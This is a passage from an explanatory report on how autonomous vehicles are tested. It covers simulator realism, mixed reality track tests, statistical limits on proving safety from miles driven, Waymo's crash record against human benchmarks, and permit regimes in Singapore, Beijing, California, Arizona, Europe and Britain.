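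These numbers are tiny and come from a toy-sized car, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulator's imperfect graphics may have exaggerated the problem. They still expect the same kinds of error, at a different size, with full-scale cars and industrial simulators. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said from experience that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing what it perceives.

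The question "How realistic is this simulator?" is therefore too broad. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues split a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, its physical movement, and the computer that runs the software. They reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. More lifelike images are welcome, but they don't show that a car that passes in the simulator will pass on the road.

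### A real car in simulated traffic

Mixed tests let the tester keep some of those parts real. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes the most compact version, in which a physical car stays on a test bench while its steering and braking move its twin through a simulated city.

At Mcity, Liu and colleagues had a real Lincoln drive round the track alone while its software, Autoware, dealt with simulated traffic that reacted to the Lincoln's position. On one lap, a virtual car ran a red light. The Lincoln slowed but still hit the virtual car, which damaged nothing. Nobody would stage that crash with two real cars, and filling the track with robotic dummies would have been impractical.

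To simplify the work, the researchers sent the virtual cars' exact positions straight to Autoware, so the Lincoln never had to detect them. Mcity's system can also draw virtual cars into the camera images, but this test left out sensing, which caused most of the trouble with the model car. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and name simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people as the two main sources of the remaining gap. They report that crashes on the track were consistent with those in simulation, but they give no counts, so the result can't be compared numerically with GoMentum's 5 out of 8.

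In *VP-AutoTest*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) at Tongji University in Shanghai ran full-size cars through five situations, including a roundabout and a left turn across traffic, first with only real cars around them and then with a mixture of real and virtual ones. The vehicles' movements in the two kinds of test correlated at 0.985 to 0.993.

Those figures overstate how closely the recordings matched, because the researchers stretched and squeezed them in time until they lined up before comparing them. This removes much of the effect of a car braking too early or too late. They also compared movements rather than pass-or-fail results. The mixed runs contained more oscillation than the real ones, which the team attributed to communication delays and simplified models of the virtual vehicles.

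Their individual cases are more persuasive. In one, three real and three virtual vehicles crossed an intersection using a method that had worked well in simulation. One real car braked more gently than its simulated version had, because real cars are tuned for comfort, and another car then stopped abruptly in the middle of the intersection. All six vehicles got through safely, but the engineers learned that the method needed more work.

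The Tongji platform can also continue a test after a safety driver has taken the wheel. Cui and colleagues cite figures suggesting that drivers make 77% of such interventions on their own judgement and not because the system has failed. It therefore often remains unclear whether the software would have handled the situation. The platform copies the scene at the moment of takeover and lets the software carry on in simulation. In the published example, the software completes its left turn without trouble because the simulated oncoming driver slows to let it through, but a real driver might not have slowed.

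### Concrete or software

A site's planner has to divide the money between roads, which are hard to rearrange, and simulation software, which may not match the real world. A developer that changes an end-to-end driving program has to test all of it again, and Driving Vision News points out that there isn't time to do that with physical cars. Most repeat testing will therefore happen in simulation, whatever the planner builds.

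Physical roads are still worth paying for where simulators are weakest. A real track provides the slopes, surfaces, glare and reflections that affect a car's sensors and tyres, and a site needs only a limited stretch of each. Software is better for supplying large numbers of other road users and varying what they do. The coverage results support this, since K-City has nearly three times Mcity's area but covered ordinary two-car encounters almost no better. Motorway driving is the main exception, because a real car needs a long straight to reach full speed and brake, and software cannot provide one.

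Mcity has ended up close to this arrangement. Its digital twin is free, and its track is open to remote users, who can control real vehicles and traffic signals there, according to the University of Michigan's *Mcity unveils digital twin*. At least six simulation companies have used the twin, so they could in principle run the same test at the same junction in their own products and compare the results with what a car did in Ann Arbor.

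Anyone who relies on a twin needs to make that kind of comparison and repeat it when the driving software, the simulator or the road surface changes. A planner should set aside track days for checking the simulator and spend some of them on cases that looked safe in simulation. A developer short of track time will usually skip those cases, and false confidence will then go unnoticed until the car is in traffic.

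## Turning test runs into an estimate of risk

An AI agent that gets one invoice in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of paying 300 test invoices in a row correctly. A clean record rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and on the roads even a very low rate can mean thousands of deaths.

### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails, and assume that the runs are independent, so that one result does not change the chances of the next. Then:

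- The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)^n.
- A clean record is only 5% likely when (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
- Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n test runs without a failure would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The true rate could lie anywhere between zero and that bound, so 3/n is not an estimate of it.

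*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that AVs do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

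That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions and to assess more common kinds of failure.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
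|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A count of *x* rare events is uncertain by about 1.96 × √x, so measuring a rate to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would need even more miles because it fails less often.

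Critics have found faults in these calculations, but none that makes test-driving a workable way to prove safety. Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. This is correct, because deaths in the same crash are not independent, but it only raises the 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected to the use of a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't use one, and the 11 billion figure involves about 99 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to work. The objection does hold for very safe cars. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a perfect fleet would need about four times as many.

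Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars enough to show they were safe before releasing them. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that showing safety would probably be easy once the cars were widely used.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and almost certainly passed 275 million in early July.

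Waymo has passed that figure but does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

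The first row shows three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and eight would be more typical, that is still 86% fewer than for human drivers. The count could rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only once it obtains a police report confirming the injury.

These figures come from the company that benefits from them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, provided an independent check. AV companies had to report every scrape to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, which makes their crash counts hard to compare. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore looked for the AV crashes that a human driver would have reported. They reduced 1,692 reports from all AV companies to 977 separate incidents, then removed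 those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

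The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people. The Austin result rests on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. That range is too wide to tell whether Waymo is better or worse than people there.

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers there. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. That allowance explains the whole difference in Phoenix, where it raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.95, but in San Francisco it only raises the figure from 1.27 to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference is probably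 due to geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS study used the whole urban area.

Waymo has a good argument for its approach, since a car that works in dense streets should be compared with people who drive in dense streets. But the 90% figure depends heavily on that adjustment. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be only 47% lower than the human rate. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its count includes injuries too slight for most people to report.

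### Empty seats and drunk drivers

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state are driven without a passenger, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Empty cars have no passengers to injure, which must make the injury figures look somewhat better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. That is a strong reply, at least to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the difference.

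The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". A city may reasonably use the average to decide whether to allow robotaxis, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to ride in one needs a tougher comparison. That comparison is hard to make because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel.

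Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence only about the streets where its cars drove. Its comparison leaves out freeways, its cities get little snow, and its cars keep to urban streets that it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out.

The crash counts include collisions that other people caused. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. A test of driving behaviour would not have caught that mechanical failure.

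For deaths, the choice of benchmark matters even more. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That is about twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each. At this rate, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles up to 2024, but that proved little, because average drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 over the same distance and would have had none about a third of the time.

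Nobody can repeat this exercise for Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or nothing about their mileage. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes.

### A driving test with 14 scenarios

Waymo gathered its evidence by driving its cars on public roads. A test site has to provide useful evidence before that stage, and the obvious model is the test that people take to get a driving licence. Kalra told Congress that passing this test shows that someone has basic skills but does not prove that they will drive safely. Liu and colleagues accept this and use two tests at Mcity. The Driver Licensing Test checks basic skills in situations that testers already know to be dangerous, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

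The licensing test has 14 scenarios, which cover the types of crash that account for 71.5% of crashes in urban driving. Liu and colleagues built each scenario in much the same way as the cut-in, grading its cases by how hard the AV has to brake. In a high-risk cut-in, the AV must brake harder than 99% of the drivers in the recordings did. Medium-risk cases require a level of braking that 1% to 10% of those drivers reached, and low-risk cases require a level that 10% to 80% reached.

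The rule for passing is severe. As with the cut-in, one collision fails a case. One failed case then fails its scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. Autoware had these results in simulation:

| Scenario | Cases passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 32 of 46 | Fail |
| AV follows another car | 40 of 40 | Pass |
| Car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 39 of 46 | Fail |
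| Oncoming car drifts out of its lane | 0 of 51 | Fail |
| AV goes straight while another car turns left | 36 of 57 | Fail |
| AV turns left | 53 of 53 | Pass |
| AV goes straight while another car turns right | 33 of 72 | Fail |
| AV turns right | 26 of 37 | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a marked crossing | 7 of 33 | Fail |
| Pedestrian uses a marked crossing | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| AV enters a roundabout | 40 of 40 | Pass |
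| Another car enters a roundabout | 19 of 74 | Fail |
| Stopped vehicle blocks part of the road | 84 of 84 | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 of 40 | Pass |

Autoware therefore passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives the number as eight, but its abstract and results agree on six.)

The pattern of failures is more useful than the score. Autoware never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing and usually hit one elsewhere. In one failure, which the researchers had graded as low-risk, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away. Autoware braked late, and never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. In another, a car turned left across its path. Autoware reacted within a second, but its braking reached only 3 metres per second squared when it needed more than 4.3. A developer would fix these failures differently, because Autoware detected the danger too late in the first and braked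 too gently in the second.

Across all the scenarios, Autoware passed 499 of 723 cases, or 69%. That pass rate is almost useless for estimating how often Autoware would crash on a real street, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

On the real track, the Tesla passed five cases with a car turning left across its path and five with the child-sized dummy. The 3/n approximation is rough for so few runs. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, or twelve days on the track for two scenarios at the GoMentum team's rate of 25 runs a day.

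### Making danger common and correcting for it

The Driving Intelligence Test makes dangerous encounters far more frequent than they are in real traffic, then corrects the results to account for this, a technique called importance sampling.

Let *x* stand for everything that happens around the AV during a trip. Write r(x) for how often *x* occurs on the road, t(x) for how often the tester makes it occur, and f(x) for the chance that the AV fails when it does. Then:

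- Real failure rate = Σ f(x) × r(x), summed over every possible *x*
- Real failure rate = Σ f(x) × [r(x) / t(x)] × t(x)

The second line multiplies and divides by t(x), which leaves the answer unchanged but makes it an average over trips that occur as often as they do in the test. The tester can run *n* test trips, weight each failure by r(x) / t(x), add up the weights and divide by *n*. A failure in a situation that the test made a thousand times too common counts for a thousandth as much.

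*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) states that this works only if anything that can happen on the road has some chance of happening in the test. Weighting cannot correct for a situation that the tester leaves out altogether.

Suppose another car runs a red light in front of the AV in one of every 10,000 real trips. A tester makes this happen in 500 of 1,000 test runs. The AV crashes in 40 of those 500 runs and in none of the others.

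- Weight of each of those crashes: 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002
- Sum of the weights: 40 × 0.0002 = 0.008
- Estimated failure rate: 0.008 / 1,000 = 0.000008, or 8 crashes per million trips

A simpler calculation confirms this. The AV crashed in 40 of 500 runs with a red-light runner, or 8%. 8% of one in 10,000 trips is 8 crashes per million trips, so a tester in ordinary traffic would need about 5 million trips to see 40 such crashes.

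The saving applies only to the danger that the tester chose. In the other 500 runs, nobody ran a red light and the AV never crashed. By the 3/n rule, those runs show only that its crash rate on such trips is below 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. Each run also has a weight of almost 2, because the test made ordinary trips about half as common as they really are, so one crash among them would have raised the estimate from 8 per million to about 2,008. The 8 per million is therefore a good estimate of the risk from red-light runners, but it could be hundreds of times lower than the AV's total risk.

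### Autoware in simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues do this for whole laps of a simulated Mcity rather than single encounters. At each moment, the program multiplies the likelihood of each move a nearby car might make by the chance that the move would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each car. It picks the car with the highest total and makes that car's dangerous moves up to 3,000 times more likely, up to a maximum probability of one in ten at intersections and one in a hundred elsewhere. Every other car drives normally. The weight for the lap is the product of the weights for all its moments.

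The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the AV, so the same test works for any AV without knowledge of its software. But if a situation is easy for people and confuses one particular AV, the program makes it little or no more frequent than in natural traffic. Finding it then takes about as long as it would in ordinary simulated driving.

Autoware's estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 0.000003 per mile, or about one every 330,000 miles. This human rate is close to the 4 crashes per million miles that IIHS researchers found in other states, so the benchmark looks reasonable. People leave many minor crashes unreported, while the simulation records every contact. Correcting for that might halve the thousandfold difference, but Autoware's crash rate would still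 be far higher than that of human drivers.

Autoware was an easy case for demonstrating the method because it crashed so often. Ordinary simulated driving would have measured its crash rate to within 20% in about 32,000 miles. The same measurement would take 32 million miles for a car as safe as an average human driver. The method would be much more useful for such a car, but Liu and colleagues have not yet published a result for one.

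Some choices in the study favoured Autoware. As in the track test, it did not have to detect the other vehicles, and the researchers excluded laps on which it got stuck. The crash rate therefore does not reflect the danger that a car stopped in a roundabout poses to the traffic behind it.

The simulated laps were at least as useful for finding faults as for estimating risk. Autoware's roundabout fault, which the developers have since fixed, appeared when another car edged slightly into its path. Autoware planned a new one to keep its distance, hit an unknown error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it.

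On other laps, Autoware crashed several times because it kept going when it had the right of way, even when an aggressive driver clearly wouldn't stop. It also stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street, because it predicted the car's movement without considering that the car had a red light. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, but the researchers learned how it looks in practice, with an AV blocking an intersection for no visible reason.

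### Is the simulated traffic right?

The correction is only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of real traffic. If cars run red lights in front of the AV on one trip in 2,000 rather than one in 10,000, the crash rate in the worked example rises from 8 per million to 40. More test runs would make the wrong estimate look more precise without revealing the mistake.

Liu and colleagues gave every simulated driver a small chance of temporarily ignoring other cars, lights and signs, then adjusted those chances to fit five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. A close match was to be expected because they had tuned the simulation to those same records, yet they present it as evidence that the simulation is realistic. Crash records from years or towns they had not used would be a better check.

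A model whose drivers crash through inattention may also include too few who deliberately speed or drive recklessly. Traffic also differs greatly from place to place, so an estimate for one city cannot simply be applied to another. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

### How many runs are really independent?

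The Tesla's ten cases came from two scenarios, with five versions of each. If a car that handles one version of a left turn will nearly always handle the others, the ten runs provide little more information than two would. With only two independent successes, the upper bound rises from 26% to 78%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, and finding it would take more runs in more kinds of situations.

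Repeating a test case helps only to the extent that the results can differ. On the GoMentum track, supposedly identical runs produced very different results, so repeating them was informative. If a simulator replays exactly the same situation to software that always reacts the same way, a thousand runs provide no more evidence than one.

A fleet has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its cars run much the same software, so they share its flaws, whereas human drivers have different bad habits. A rare event such as a flood or a power cut could trigger the same flaw across a city in one afternoon, even after millions of miles without any sign of it.

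### Does the software stay the same?

Waymo's comparison pools all the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, across many software versions, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. Researchers have long pooled data from different models and makers in a similar way to evaluate technologies such as automatic braking. The result describes Waymo's record so far. Whether it also describes the newest version depends on how much that version differs from earlier ones.

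Suppose Waymo replaced its software every three months. At the current pace, each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national human rate. Injuries are frequent enough to measure in that time. At recent rates, Waymo would expect about 34 injury crashes over those miles, compared with about 190 for human drivers, so a version that doubled Waymo's injury rate would soon stand out. Regulators could check each version for injuries, but for deaths they would still have to rely on data from older versions and hope the new one is no worse.

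*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for system safety engineers, calls the assumption that nothing changes "normally wrong". Its author, who had worked on a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study, still finds the simple calculation useful because a company has claimed too much if its claim fails even when every mile counts in its favour.

The follow-up is about how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose a car's engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that it causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, and see a 10% chance that some mistake has made it cause twice as many. About 36 million miles without a death would make them 95% sure that it is safer than human drivers. If they had started out only 50% sure, they would need about 142 million. Track and simulator tests can greatly reduce the miles a fleet needs to drive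 if they justify the higher starting figure, but that figure has to come from evidence that outsiders can check, since any company could claim to be 90% sure.

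## Permits, pilot zones and what operators had to report

In Singapore, every AV must pass a test on the CETRAN circuit before it can drive on public streets, and a government agency then decides what the vehicle may do next. In the United States, no federal agency gives such a test, and the company largely decides for itself when its car is ready.

### Singapore's path to an empty driver's seat

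The first test, Milestone 1, resembles the driving test for human learners. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a vehicle that met a person on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy, and another dummy standing still in the middle of the road. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) ran the test jointly with the Traffic Police, according to *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (Lam, 2018), written on the LTA's behalf.

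Under LTA's guide for applicants, a developer with an established product must have run several vehicles in similar service for at least a year. After Milestone 1, the developer demonstrates the vehicle on the intended route, submits its operating procedures for review, and shows that its staff can supervise the vehicle remotely. In the Deployment Readiness Assessment that follows, the vehicle drives its real route for a set period with an operator on board, and LTA judges the data. The vehicle may run without an operator on board only after this assessment.

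Developers whose vehicles are still experimental take longer. To test in heavy traffic or at complicated junctions, they must also pass Milestone 2, which adds simulation, harder manoeuvres on the circuit and a test on a public road. They keep an operator on board until they have built up a good record and can submit the vehicle as an established product.

CETRAN told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that the resulting licence specifies the trial area, the hours, the permitted weather and whether a safety driver must be present. In effect, this makes the vehicle's operational design domain a legal limit.

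In May 2026 a member of parliament asked what measurable standards a vehicle had to meet in the readiness assessment. Singapore's Ministry of Transport answered in *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026) that a vehicle must cover "sufficient distance" on its route without a safety operator stepping in, and must cope with the traffic situations there. The minister gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how demanding the tests are.

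There is also no public pass rate. The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S'pore's roads* (2022) reports that more than 40 vehicles had been approved for roads since CETRAN's founding, but not how many failed. Forty passes in 42 attempts would suggest that the test is easy or that weak developers stay away, while 40 in 200 would suggest that it is hard. Several of the vehicles may also share a design, in which case fewer systems than vehicles have passed.

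CETRAN has a slightly awkward combination of roles. A conference presentation by CETRAN's de Boer lists them as developing the test procedures, carrying out tests for LTA, leading work on the technical standard and supporting developers. A small country may not have enough specialists to staff four separate bodies, and LTA, not CETRAN, issues the licence. Still, a body that both tests developers and supports them should publish more than the names of those that passed.

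### Thirty vehicles, seven incidents

Singapore began publishing results from autonomous vehicles on its streets on 4 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026), the first quarterly report from the Land Transport Authority (LTA) covers 30 approved vehicles, which gave 35,600 passenger rides between January and September, and seven incidents, none with injuries. LTA found the autonomous vehicle blameless in two of the incidents. The authorities considered two others to be breaches of traffic rules, according to Lim's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026).

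According to *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026), LTA wants the report to give the public a consistent basis for judging AVs. The first issue doesn't quite do this. It gives the distance driven from January to September but the incidents from July to early December, so readers can't calculate an incident rate. In January, a ComfortDelGro vehicle hit a road divider just after its safety officer had taken over. The seven reported incidents leave out this collision, and Wong's headline calls January to September "accident-free".

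The distance is also short, at about 118,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below about 25 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its American cities is 3.77. Singapore's roads are different, and most of these vehicles had someone on board to intervene. But even if the report's dates had lined up, the record would have been too short to show that the vehicles match human drivers.

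LTA knows much more than it publishes. Operators must send it their black-box data every day, according to AA Highway's *Hands off the wheel*. *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, explains that LTA investigates incidents with the Traffic Police and the fleet operators. Operators have to take part because they understand their own systems, but their involvement makes it more important for LTA to publish how it reached its findings.

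### Five thousand kilometres on a closed field

Beijing also required closed testing before it issued a street permit, but it relied more on distance driven. Under its 2018 rules, a vehicle had to drive 5,000 kilometres in designated test fields and then pass an assessment, according to China Services Info's *Beijing releases licenses for self-driving car road testing*. Test drivers needed at least 50 hours of training.

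The city's first test field covered about 13 hectares. If it were square, a lap around the edge would be 1.4 kilometres, and driving 5,000 kilometres would take about 3,500 laps. That much driving would expose a loose cable or software that crashes every few hours. It would reveal much less about how the car handles surprises, because after the first few hundred laps the only surprises would be those the staff staged.

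The licence lasted 30 days, and the holder could renew it only after another assessment. This was an advantage over most permit systems, which examine a vehicle once even though its software may change every few weeks.

Beijing published annual reports on its road tests. CnTechPost (2020) reported that 12 companies drove 880,000 kilometres in 2019. For 2020, China Daily reported 73 cars and just over a million kilometres, and said more than 90% of the people who had hailed Baidu's cars would do so again. These figures describe activity and popularity. China Services Info's *Clearer view on self-driving cars offered in road tests report* gives a cruder measure of safety, treating 100,000 kilometres without an accident as a basic threshold for self-driving ability. By the 3/n rule, that distance (62,000 miles) shows only that the crash rate is below 48 per million miles. The insurers' institute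 found a rate of about 4 for human drivers in American cities, so a car that crashed ten times as often as they do would still have about an 8% chance of meeting the threshold.

### California and Arizona take the company's word

California has the strictest permit system of the large American AV markets, but even there no state examiner test-drives the vehicle. Before testing on public roads, a company certifies that it has tested the vehicle under controlled conditions resembling those it will meet, and has judged it safe. The company chooses the track, the tests and the pass mark. It must test with a safety driver before it tests without one, as Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) describes. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether robotaxis may carry paying passengers.

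In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its autonomous vehicle regulations. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Companies now have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) lists this among the more rigorous requirements that come with permission to test driverless lorries. The evidence can include track results. But a company writing its own safety case will naturally choose results that support it, so the safety case's value depends largely on whether the DMV has engineers who can find what is missing.

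The new rules also give the DMV sanctions between a warning and a ban. It can limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut down a fleet will hesitate to use it over a minor fault.

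Arizona requires much less than California. Its governor invited AV testing by executive order in 2015, and a 2021 law requires companies to declare in writing that a driverless vehicle can obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails. They must also explain to the police how to deal with the vehicle. The state set no driving test and did not require annual reports like California's. That made Phoenix attractive to developers, and Waymo's record there eventually turned out well. But Arizona could not have known that in advance, and a careless company could have started testing there just as easily.

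### Henry Liu's driving test

In October 2024 Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, called for a national driving test that AVs would have to pass before going on public roads. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that Liu wanted the test to cover turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. The federal government had only voluntary guidelines, and investigated vehicles after serious incidents. Liu pointed out that Europe and China already used outside testers.

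A common objection, which Krisher attributes to Elon Musk, is that federal regulation holds back innovation. Liu replied that a company confident enough to deploy on a large scale should find a basic test easy, and that passing it would soften resistance from cities. This is a good answer to concerns about the burden on companies, but it also implies that all the serious companies would pass, so the test would not distinguish between them.

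Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long made the deeper objection that a human driving test is short because the examiner can assume abilities an AV may lack. A 17-year-old who stops for one pedestrian will also recognise a pedestrian in a chicken costume, but an AV that stops for the test dummy may have learned to recognise only dummies. Liu never claimed that a pass proves a car is safe, though, and the test would still keep out cars that cannot stop even for the dummy.

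Liu has an interest in the proposal because Mcity would be an obvious place to hold the test, but the case for a minimum standard does not depend on where the test is held. Autoware failed eight of Mcity's 14 scenarios in simulation, yet a start-up could download it for free, install it in a car and declare the car ready.

### Approval in Europe and Britain

European countries approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a national authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, examines the maker's safety documents and checks the vehicle on a track and on the road. The UN regulations of June 2026 also include track tests. These tests check the maker's claims on a small sample of cases, and nobody expects them to establish a crash rate.

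An earlier UN regulation, from 2020, shows how to make such a small sample informative. It covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane and brake for traffic. The maker knows the kinds of test, such as another car cutting in, but the testing organisation chooses the exact speeds and distances. The maker therefore cannot tune the car to one particular cut-in and has to prepare it for cut-ins in general, which is the goal.

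In Europe, carmakers usually pay the organisation that tests their cars and can choose the country in which they apply. This is a weakness of the system, because an organisation with a reputation for failing cars may lose business.

The "self-driving test" in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a legal definition, which a vehicle satisfies if it can travel safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it. The act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", a tougher comparison than the human average that Waymo uses. Later regulations will settle what evidence a company must supply, including any track tests. The government has been aiming to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Permits for earlier passenger pilots come under a separate part of the act.

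The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give misleading information. This may improve the quality of evidence more than another day of track testing would, because regulators get most of their information about an AV from the company that built it.

### A test that everyone passes

Suppose one applicant in ten has an unsafe car, and every safe car passes the compulsory test. If 90% of the unsafe cars also pass, a pass lowers the chance that a car is unsafe only from 10% to about 9%, so the test is a formality. If only 20% of the unsafe cars pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%.

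| | Test that 90% of unsafe cars pass | Test that 20% of unsafe cars pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cars passing, per 1,000 applicants | 900 | 900 |
| Unsafe cars passing | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that a car that passed is unsafe | 9.1% | 2.2% |

In both columns more than 90% of applicants pass, so a high pass rate alone does not make a test worthless. The regulator also needs to know how many bad cars would pass. To find out, it could send some through the circuit, such as a car running old software with known faults or one with a disabled sensor, and see whether the examiners notice. If Singapore or Beijing has done this, neither has made the results prominent.

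If retakes are allowed, an unsafe car with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A developer that fixes the fault between attempts has used the test well, but one that just tries again can pass by luck with a car that is still unsafe. The permit file should therefore record every attempt and what changed between them, and the public should at least see the totals.

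### California counts the takeovers

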